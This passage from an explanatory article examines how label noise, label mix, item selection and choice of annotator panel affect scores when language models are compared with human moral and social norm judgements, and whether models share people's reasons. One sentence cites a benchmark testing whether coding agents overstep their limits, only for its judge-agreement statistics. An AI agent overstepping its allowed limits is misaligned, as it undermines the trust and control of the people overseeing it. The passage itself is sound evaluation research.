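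The same arithmetic applies to older results, such as those from ConfAIde. For ratings on a scale, Krippendorff's alpha is close to the reliability of a single rater. ConfAIde's first two tiers had five raters per item and alphas of 0.19 to 0.34, which imply a ceiling on the correlation of between about 0.73 and 0.85. GPT-4's correlation of 0.76 on the short stories may therefore have been close to the best possible. Its correlation of 0.47 on the one-sentence vignettes was well below the ceiling, so noise in the labels can't be the main reason it was low.

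### When some items are noisier than others

The derivation gives every item the same amount of noise, but people agree about kicking a dog and disagree about reading in church. Some datasets also have more ratings for some items than for others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for both. Write $V$ for the variance of the average ratings across $n$ items. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with a variance of $s_i^2$, the noise in its average is $s_i^2/m_i$, and

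$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{V - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{V}}$$

The numerator is the variance that would remain without the noise. Suppose a dataset has five ratings per item, and half of its items are clear ($s_i^2 = 0.5$) and half are disputed ($s_i^2 = 2.5$). The noise is then 0.1 on the clear items and 0.5 on the disputed ones, an average of 0.3. If $V$ is 1.2 in the whole dataset and in each half, the ceiling is 0.87 overall, 0.96 for the clear items and 0.76 for the disputed ones. A model with a correlation of 0.75 throughout would be almost at the ceiling on the disputed items but well below it on the clear ones.

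If every item has the same number of ratings, this formula gives the same overall ceiling as the square root of reliability estimated in the usual way. The formula matters most when some items have more ratings than others, for instance because researchers collect extra ratings for difficult items.

Cumlin tested the formula on ratings of speech, films and music by splitting the raters of each dataset in two. If the formula works, the square of its result should predict the correlation between the halves. For one film dataset, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73. A standard reliability measure designed for items with equal numbers of ratings gave 0.90, probably because some films had five ratings and others had hundreds. The prediction was less accurate for one speech dataset (0.26 against 0.30).

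Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. ConfAIde's first tier has only ten items. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have fewer than three ratings, so estimating the noise in their labels would require collecting more ratings.

Even when noisy labels lower the ceiling, a low score can be partly due to a weak model. Cumlin also examined a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.39, while the ceiling set by noise in those ratings was 0.70. Better labels and a better model would both have helped.

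### The highest accuracy a model can expect

For yes-or-no labels, the ceiling depends on how often a small panel's majority matches the population's. If a share $p$ of the population calls an act wrong, the probability that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators do so is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78 per cent. In the other 22 per cent of cases, the gold label is "not wrong" even though most people would answer "wrong". Even a perfect predictor has no information about which three people the researchers asked. Its best answer is always "wrong", so its expected score on items like this is at most 78 per cent.

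| Share of the population calling the act wrong | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average over its items. If half the items split the population 90–10 and half split it 60–40, the ceiling with three annotators per item is 81 per cent. A score of 95 per cent on a large dataset like this would be suspicious, because the model would need information about the particular panel's answers, perhaps from test labels that had leaked into its training data.

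Dataset builders can raise the ceiling by discarding disputed items. Under the four-out-of-five rule for commonsense items in ETHICS, an item that splits the population 60–40 would pass 42 per cent of the time. The rule would raise the ceiling for such items from 68 to 79 per cent, but about a fifth of those that passed would be wrongly labelled with the minority's answer, even though all of them would appear to have strong support.

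Researchers usually don't know what share of the population holds each view, so they have to estimate it from the votes. Lourie and colleagues worked out a way to do this for Scruples, which has 32,766 Reddit anecdotes with a median of eight verdicts each. They imagined an oracle that knows how likely a random community member is to give each verdict, but not how the actual voters chose. Their method works in three steps:

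1. Use all the anecdotes to estimate how lopsided or divided opinion typically is.
2. Combine that pattern with the votes on each anecdote to estimate the range of splits that could have produced them.
3. Calculate the score the oracle would get, on average, over those splits.

In simulations with only three annotators per item, the method estimated the oracle's accuracy to within about 1 per cent.

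| Scruples test (macro F1, from 0 to 1) | Estimated best score | Human | Best model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in the wrong in the anecdote? | 0.707 | 0.490 | 0.305 |
| Which of two actions is less ethical? | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.783 |

Macro F1 combines the share of a model's verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and it gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. The models were versions of RoBERTa, which has long been superseded. On the pairs of actions, the best model scored close to the estimated limit. On the anecdotes, disagreement lowered the estimated limit from a perfect score of 1 to 0.707, and the model fell short of that limit by an even larger margin.

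The human score was well below the estimated limit because it reflects individual answers, while the oracle's answers are based on what everyone thinks on average. The limit is approximate, partly because the oracle always gives the most likely verdict, which isn't the best strategy for macro F1. The calculation also treats votes as independent, but Reddit users can read each other's comments before they decide, so some majorities may be more lopsided than people's private opinions.

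### How many people would agree with the verdict?

These ceilings rise as panels grow. If 70 per cent of a population calls an act wrong, a panel of 101 people will almost always produce the label "wrong", and a perfect predictor could score nearly 100 per cent on average, even though three people in ten would disagree with its answer.

Gordon and colleagues proposed scoring a model against individual people to keep that disagreement visible. To avoid penalising the model for slips, they compare it with each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Their method, which they call disagreement deconvolution, first estimates the probability $f$ that an annotator's answer differs from their primary label. Two answers from the same person conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

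$$r = 2f(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

With the 29 per cent rate of self-contradiction reported earlier, $f$ is about 18 per cent. For a two-way choice, they then correct the observed share $p$ of people who gave an answer:

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

A 60–40 split becomes roughly 65–35. Removing the inconsistency makes the majority a little larger, but a large minority remains.

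Gordon and colleagues applied this to an oracle that always gives the majority label, and so would get a perfect score on an ordinary test.

| Task | Scored against every answer | Scored against primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
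| Meanings of words in sentences (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. For adult content, removing the inconsistency barely changed the result, which suggests that the annotators really held different views. Removing it made a larger difference for credibility, but that dataset had no repeated questions, so Gordon and colleagues had to infer the inconsistency from patterns across annotators.

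A real toxicity classifier from 2021 scored 0.97 on the ordinary test but 0.73 on theirs, about the same as the oracle. Engineers could have kept raising the ordinary score without producing verdicts that many more people agreed with.

The exact figures depend on the method. The oracle scored 0.81 on the toxicity data when inconsistency was inferred from patterns across annotators instead of from repeated questions. Gordon and colleagues also checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times, and the correction moved the oracle's accuracy only 27 per cent of the way towards the figure based on people's usual answers. Some annotators who switch between two answers might accept either, in which case the method is too harsh on a model that gives the less usual one.

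### Checking the clear cases separately

Noise can also make a model look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Correlation* (2024), using a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used Krippendorff's alpha to compare how much the people agreed with one another and how much Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, agreed with the human majority.

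| Agreement among the five people | Share of items | Between people | Between the model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the model seemed to match people slightly better than they matched each other. But on the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11 per cent of the time. These mistakes were not visible in the overall figure because the model's apparent advantage on the disputed items offset them.

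That advantage comes partly from the comparison itself. The majority label of five people is less noisy than one person's label, so comparing a model with the majority involves less noise than comparing two individuals. Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random. When two people disagree about an item, a third label can't make the agreement worse, so even random answers appear to perform reasonably well in a dataset with enough disputed items.

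The comparison on unanimous items is also lopsided, but it favours the human annotators. Their alpha is 1.00 because the researchers selected items with no disagreement, so any mistake puts the model behind. The model's error rate on those items is more informative than the gap between its alpha and theirs. On a norm dataset, it would show how often a model misjudges conduct that the whole panel agreed on. The large errors on EAPrivacy's least disputed actions were mistakes of this kind.

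For ratings that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a gold label. It groups items by their median human rating, then compares how people's and the model's ratings are spread within each group:

$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\, JS(P_r^{\text{human}}, P_r^{\text{model}})$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of items with a median rating of $r$, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it scored 0.36 over all items and a much worse 0.69 on the items where all three human raters agreed. Part of the reason, visible in a chart of the ratings, is that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the human median was 5 for over 24 per cent of the summaries.

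Grouping items by their median human rating can hide a model's errors on individual items. Suppose people rate one summary 2, 3 and 3 and another 3, 3 and 4. Both have a median of 3, so they fall in the same group. A model that swaps the two sets of ratings still gets a perfect score of 0, because the measure compares ratings only at the group level. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting agreement separately for items on which people agree. Whether a model should match the full spread of answers at all is a separate question.

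A newer dataset shows the same rise in agreement on clear cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people judge each reply a model wrote in a conversation, for instance on how closely its content matched that of a scriptwriter's reply. A language model also judged the replies. On a graded scale, its agreement with the most common human answer was 0.34 where two of the five people had chosen that answer, 0.38 where three or four had, and 0.63 where all five had.

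Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. But an answer chosen by two people out of five is also a very unreliable label, so some of the model's apparent failures may have been due to bad labels. The 0.63 is harder to attribute to bad labels, because it comes from replies on which the panel was unanimous.

### How the voting rule changes the result

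Researchers can get different results from the same annotators and answers by combining the votes differently. Suppose each of three annotators independently flags a harmless-looking reply 20 per cent of the time. If one flag is enough, 49 per cent of these replies count as violations. A majority rule gives 10 per cent, and a rule requiring all three flags gives less than 1 per cent.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help users break professional codes of ethics, such as those for Russian notaries and doctors. It pairs each improper request with a legitimate one set in the same situation. Three specialists judged whether each of 660 replies to legitimate requests nevertheless broke the relevant clause, and an adjudicator decided the cases they left unsettled.

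| How the human judgements were combined | Share of replies labelled violations |
|---|---|
| The adjudicator's label decides | 13.6% |
| A majority decides, and the adjudicator only breaks ties | 18.9% |
| Every individual judgement counts | 21.3% |

Using the majority label instead of the adjudicator's adds 35 violations, even though the models' outputs and the annotators' judgements stay the same. The 95 per cent interval around the 13.6 per cent figure runs from 8.8 to 18.9 per cent, so the choice of rule affects the score about as much as which tasks happened to be sampled.

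The rule also affects how closely the benchmark's judge seems to match people. The judge, a language model, found violations in 12.3 per cent of the same replies. Anichkov and colleagues found that this did not differ significantly from the adjudicated 13.6 per cent, and concluded that people flag legitimate requests no less often than the judge does. The judge would have looked considerably more lenient than people if they had compared it with the majority's 18.9 per cent. An adjudicator may be right to overrule a majority that misread a clause, but doing so replaces three people's judgement with one person's.

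### When the disagreement is about values

Correcting for annotator noise works best when annotators are all trying to report the same thing and sometimes get it wrong. If a model's correlation with a panel is 0.60 and noise sets the ceiling at 0.75, dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80, an estimate of the model's correlation with the population's true averages. But where people hold different values, the true average may not describe anyone's norm.

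Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents come from families that keep their shoes on indoors, and they rate doing so 5 out of 5. The other 40 per cent come from families that forbid it, and they rate it 1. The average is 3.4. A panel of 100 residents would estimate that average well, and its majority label would almost always be "acceptable". A model that answered "acceptable" would get full marks, even though this would be bad advice for visitors to 40 per cent of homes. A larger panel or a better model would not solve this, because the label already reflects the town's majority view accurately.

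Disagreement deconvolution would at least show that no single verdict could satisfy more than 60 per cent of residents, but it couldn't determine which verdict is right for a particular home. The formulas also assume that raters deviate from the average independently, whereas people from the same community tend to deviate in the same direction. A panel from one community can therefore have excellent reliability and still record the wrong norm for another.

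Researchers can check for this situation by calculating agreement within each group as well as across the whole panel. In the imaginary town, families of each type would agree perfectly among themselves, which would show that the town has two clear norms and that the question did not specify which one applied. Researchers can also ask annotators what the group expects, which removes differences in personal opinion from the labels. In the invented office, two randomly chosen employees would disagree 32 per cent of the time about whether leaving at five is acceptable, but only 18 per cent of the time about what most of their colleagues would say.

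## How does the choice of items and annotators change the score?

Researchers choose which situations to describe and whom to ask about them. Either choice can greatly change the same model's score, even when the labels are free of noise.

### When most items share a label

Whether an accuracy of 90 per cent is good depends on the label mix, the share of items with each gold label. A program that gives every item the same label scores 90 per cent if 90 per cent of items have that label, but 50 per cent if only half do.

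Kappa is zero for such a program but, like alpha, it depends on the label mix. For example, a model might match 90 per cent of the gold labels and use each label as often as the dataset does. With an even mix, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. With a 90–10 mix, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

Part of this drop occurs because the model recognises a smaller share of the unacceptable acts, finding 45 of the 50 in the even mix but only five of the ten in the 90–10 mix. To isolate the effect of the mix, suppose that a model recognises 90 per cent of acceptable acts and 90 per cent of unacceptable ones in both mixes.

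| Items labelled "acceptable" | Accuracy of always answering "acceptable" | Model's accuracy | Model's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 0.14 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14 with no change in the model's skill. The low figure is still informative, because in the last row the model wrongly flags 11 acceptable acts for every unacceptable one it catches, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the flags. But kappa doesn't show that a model with 0.59 on one dataset is worse than a model with 0.80 on another.

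Kappa can be negative when two raters agree almost all the time. If each flags two acts out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 per cent of acts. Chance agreement is 96.08 per cent, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, had this problem. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed. Because these violations were so rare, the negative figures are weak evidence that the judge can't recognise them.

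The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large for current models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9 per cent of the labels but had a kappa of 0.51. Together these figures imply a chance agreement of about 69 per cent, so the labels were probably unbalanced. The paper's explanation for the gap, that the labels were balanced, can't be right because two equally common labels would give a chance agreement of 50 per cent.

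*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of each category that a model gets right. This gives 90 per cent in every row of the table above, and 50 per cent for a program that always gives the same answer. The paper also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answers are known, but five people's labels for a norm are not known true answers. Balanced accuracy is unstable when one label is rare. In ConfAIde's third tier, only nine of 270 scenarios had a majority for revealing the secret, so each of those nine would change the score by more than five percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which is safer than relying on any one of them.

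Scoring related items together is another way to stop a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of images that differ in one detail of conduct. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four. Four is offensive because the word sounds like "death". Each image follows a local norm, violates one or is neutral, and the two images in a pair always have different labels. A model that called every image neutral would label about 43 per cent of images correctly but wouldn't get both images right in any pair.

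The label mix still affects the score. In 63.7 per cent of pairs, one image follows a norm and the other is neutral. Guessing at random between those two labels for each image would get a quarter of these pairs right, or 15.9 per cent of all pairs. Three of the 12 best models scored lower, and the top model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3 per cent.

### When the items are far apart

For ratings on a scale, the spread of the items has a similar effect. Suppose a model's rating of each item is the human average plus an error unrelated to that average. If the human averages have a standard deviation of $s$ across items and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

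$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With $e = 1$, the correlation is 0.93 if $s$ is 2.5 and 0.45 if $s$ is 0.5. The model is off by about 0.8 points on average in both cases.

A researcher can get a large $s$ by mixing obvious violations, such as robbing a neighbour, with blameless acts, such as thanking one. A test of whether to eat, read or take a phone call on a bus would have a much smaller $s$. The first test makes a model look better, although people are more likely to need advice on the second kind of question.

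A very crude model can do well on the first test. Suppose half the items have human averages around 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other half around 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model that rates every item in the first half 1.5 and every item in the second 7.5 has a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, even though it can't distinguish a rude act from a cruel one. Researchers could expose this by also reporting the correlation within each half, the mean absolute error and the spread of the human averages.

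In the study of 90 societies by Eriksson and colleagues, spread probably also affected how well models predicted which societies approved of a scenario more. For each of the four models, the correlation was about 0.06 higher when the standard deviation between societies was 0.1 points larger, after allowing for how vulgar respondents found the behaviour. The formula predicts a rise of this kind, but models may also know more about customs that differ noticeably between countries.

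The choice of behaviours mattered even more. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. GPT-5 would therefore have appeared to know much more about cultural differences on a benchmark about courtship than on one about conversation.

### Dropping the contested items

Dataset builders often remove items on which annotators disagree. For the commonsense part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues required agreement among workers and Reddit voters. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, removed highly sexual or political Reddit posts, and sampled the remaining posts so that "wrong" and "not wrong" were equally common.

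Newer datasets also leave out items that divide annotators. *JETHICS* excludes examples on which its Japanese annotators were split. Yerukola and colleagues recruited three annotators from the relevant country to judge their image pairs. They kept a pair only if a majority agreed on the labels, the annotators confirmed that both images showed the same norm, and neither image was a bad match for its description. This reduced 8,456 candidate pairs to 3,272. Some pairs were dropped because of bad images, so the figures don't show how many of the norms were contested.

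Yerukola and colleagues also screened the annotators, admitting only those who got at least four of five unambiguous pairs right. Like the vetting of workers for Scruples, this could exclude someone with an unusual view, though probably not often if the pairs really are unambiguous.

Filtering for clear cases is a good way to test whether a model has basic competence. A model that approves of kicking a dog fails by almost any group's standards, and its developers can find this out without deciding whose norms should count. The labels for these cases are also less noisy.

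When a dataset's builders drop contested items, the score no longer measures performance on harder cases. Suppose two models both get 95 per cent of clear items right, but Model A gets 60 per cent of contested items right and Model B gets 80 per cent. (For a contested item, "right" here means matching the norm of the group in question.) If half the items are contested, Model A scores 77.5 per cent and Model B scores 87.5 per cent. If the builders drop the contested items, both models score 95 per cent, which hides the only difference between them.

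Builders can avoid this by keeping contested items in a separate set. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which votes split 60–40 or closer, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. The three models, all from around 2019, had an ROC AUC of 0.56 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. They were poor at identifying the posts people disagreed about, which the main test couldn't reveal.

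Filtering can also make different cultures look more alike. Hendrycks and colleagues asked ten annotators from India to relabel each short commonsense item in the test set, and the majority matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences. But the items were mostly on uncontroversial topics and had already passed a filter for agreement among English speakers. The result is good evidence that Indian and American annotators agree about clear cases, but it can't show how often they agree about the cases that the filter removed.

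### Two reliable panels and two very different scores

Two different kinds of panel can give very different labels even if each is reliable. Narayanan (2026) demonstrated this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* using SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The study concerns the quality of summaries rather than social norms, but few datasets have two panels rate the same items separately.

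Narayanan had the language model Qwen2.5-32B rate the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then correlated its ratings with each panel's average.

| Quality | Model and experts | Model and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
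| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The model looks like a fairly good judge of summaries when compared only with the experts' ratings, but useless when compared only with the crowdworkers'. A better model wouldn't have agreed more with the crowdworkers. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times larger, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

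Noise doesn't explain the gap either. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so the ceiling on the correlation was about 0.9 for both. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, but they were apparently judging something different from what the experts judged. Which system wrote a summary accounted for 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1 per cent in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was summarised than on which system wrote the summary.

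The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, so some of their reliability came from seeing those scores. The crowdworkers rated everything once, without seeing anyone else's scores. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap or claim that the experts were right, although the SummEval paper favors the experts' ratings.

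The size of this gap can't be used to predict how large it would be for norm datasets. Crowdworkers may know as much about queuing as anyone does, and the Indian and American panels agreed closely on the clear cases in ETHICS. But here too, correcting for noise won't reveal that a reliable panel is the wrong one. To check this for a dataset on conduct in church, researchers would have to give the same items to both regular worshippers and crowdworkers.

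### Do models match some groups better than others?

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* looked for differences between groups within a norm dataset. It compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on the 400 Social Chemistry 101 rules that have 50 ratings each, using the question about what share of people probably agree with each rule.

To score the answers, the paper introduces the Absolute Distance Alignment Metric, or ADA-Met. It numbers the question's five options from 0 (under 1 per cent) to 4 (over 90 per cent) and measures the distance between the model's answer $m_i$ and the group's most common answer, or mode:

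$$\text{ADA-Met} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{mode}_i - m_i\,\right|$$

A score of 0 means the model always gave the group's most common answer, and 4 is the worst possible score. If most annotators think 75 to 90 per cent of people would agree that it is rude to run a blender at 5am, a model that answers "over 90 per cent" is off by 1, and one that answers "under 1 per cent" is off by 3. An accuracy score would count both answers as equally wrong.

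Nine of the 11 models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models came closest to people earning under $30,000. The paper concludes that models align best with younger and higher-income people, but its results support the conclusion about age better than the one about income. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

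Even the finding about age is tentative. The annotators' alpha was −0.03, so they agreed no more than expected by chance. Either people disagreed about nearly every rule, in which case a small group's most common answer is largely luck, or their answers varied little from rule to rule. In the second case, a model could get a good ADA-Met score by repeating one answer, just as a constant answer gets high accuracy when most items share a label.

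The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On rules taken from Reddit confessions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77 with a plain list of options, 2.56 when the prompt described each option, and 1.18 when it put the descriptions in a table. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.73, 1.11 and 0.61 on the same three prompts. Lower scores are better, so Llama did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain list but worse with the other two prompts.

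Even a large panel may have too few people in each demographic group to compare the groups reliably. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated as safe or unsafe by the same 112 people. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the panel's average ratings, while the median annotator's had a correlation of 0.51. The annotators belonged to ten groups defined by race and gender, so each group had only about 11 people on average.

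To test whether GPT-4 matched some groups better, Movva and colleagues shuffled the group labels 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations. Every group's real correlation was within the range that shuffling produced, but the ranges were wide. For Latina women, random groups of the same size had correlations between 0.44 and 0.64, so GPT-4 could have matched them noticeably better or worse than average without the test detecting it. They rightly conclude that they had too little data to tell whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others.

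People within a group also differed a lot. Across all annotators, individual correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so knowing someone's race and gender often did little to predict how well GPT-4 would match them. A panel with the right proportions of each group could still leave out differences that matter more, such as whether someone has been harassed online.

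In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human ratings of offensive language from five datasets. The models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. The only difference that held in all five, at least when the researchers averaged each group's labels, was that the models agreed more with White annotators than with Black annotators. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.67 with White annotators and 0.42 with Black annotators in one dataset, but 0.47 and 0.42 in another.

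Panel size could account for some of this gap. Every dataset had many more ratings from White annotators, and the highest agreement a model can reach is lower for averages over fewer people. Panel size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Alipour and colleagues also compared the models with individual annotators, which avoids this effect, and again found closer agreement with White annotators.

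Race and gender still explained very little about when a model would agree with a particular person, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 means the predictors are useless. The score rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added three predictors: how divided people were about the text, how harshly the annotator judged it, and how closely the annotator agreed with their own group. The comparison favours the added predictors a little, because they were calculated from the labels themselves, but 0.015 is very low even without the comparison.

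### Comparing countries

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some moral questions in the World Values Survey may get similar average answers in every country, while others divide countries sharply. A test of cultural knowledge therefore needs items on which countries differ, and annotators from those countries.

The survey by Eriksson and colleagues has both. These are the models' average correlations within societies, by region. "West" covers Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and a few other places.

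| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The choice of region changes the correlation more than the choice of model does. Claims that models predict the average rating better than individual people do depend even more on the country. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions were closer to the average than 99 per cent of respondents' own ratings in one society, but only 4 per cent in another.

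The models may predict African norms less accurately because they have seen less text from Africa, but the spread of the ratings could also explain the gap. In less developed societies, the average ratings of different scenarios tended to be closer together, which lowers correlations. The models also exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so they would make larger errors where the real differences were small. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for this spread and for how unusual each society's norms were, most of the link between development and accuracy disappeared, and for two of the four models no clear link remained. However, development and spread were strongly correlated (0.71), so the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

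Prompting the models in the local language slightly raised the average correlation across 16 societies, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models could reproduce the differences between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

When a benchmark combines countries into one score, the number of items from each country also affects that score. Yerukola and colleagues found that models did worst on images from sub-Saharan Africa and from southern and south-eastern Asia. Their benchmark has 410 pairs from Vietnam and 92 from the United States, so Vietnamese norms have more than four times the weight of American ones in the overall score. Averaging within each country first would give the two equal weight.

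## Does giving the same verdict mean judging or acting the same way?

A model can match nearly every verdict of a well-chosen panel without weighing the same considerations as the panel or acting in line with those verdicts. Researchers have strong evidence that models act against their own verdicts. The evidence that models reach people's verdicts for different reasons is weaker, mainly because people also give different reasons from one another.

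### Comparing reasons

Suppose a panel of annotators and a model agree that it's wrong to skip a friend's wedding after promising to come. An annotator's verdict might be based on the broken promise, and the model's on the friend's hurt feelings. If the friend didn't mind, the annotator might still call it wrong and the model might not.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for differences of this kind. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, favouring items that seemed to turn on moral considerations. Three people judged each item and gave reasons. They came from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background. Seven models did the same task. In three parts of the dataset, everyone chose reasons from a fixed menu:

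- **Commonsense:** for acts judged wrong, one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.
- **Deontology:** whether an excuse for not doing something is irrelevant, morally wrong, morally right or based on impossibility, plus the same ten principles where they apply.
- **Justice:** one reason, such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Four smaller open models matched it on 79 to 86 per cent.

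Where people could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of principles that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, they share one of the three principles they picked between them, so the index is 0.33. For the single-choice questions, the figures below are the proportion of pairs that gave the same answer.

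| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology principles (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Deontology, status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice, reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that high agreement on verdicts doesn't imply agreement on moral grounds. But this is nearly as true of two people as of a person and a model. The overlap in moral grounds between a person and a model is 83 to 89 per cent of the overlap between two people.

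The overall pattern of reasons is better evidence of a difference, because the models' choices lean in one direction, which random disagreement wouldn't cause. In deontology, annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, whereas the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Promise-keeping was the annotators' most frequent principle in deontology, at 26.9 per cent, and the models used it much less.

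Even so, stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, and annotators could choose only one answer. Five annotators with similar backgrounds may simply have interpreted the options in the same way. The comparison of patterns also covers all items, not just those where people and models gave the same verdict.

### Two kappas with different baselines

Machidon and colleagues also report chance-corrected agreement, and those figures make the models look better than they are. The frontier models have a Cohen's kappa of 0.849 to 0.857 with the majority, while Fleiss's kappa among the annotators is only 0.755. Yet raw agreement is almost the same, at 0.889 for the best model and 0.881 for people. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

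$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

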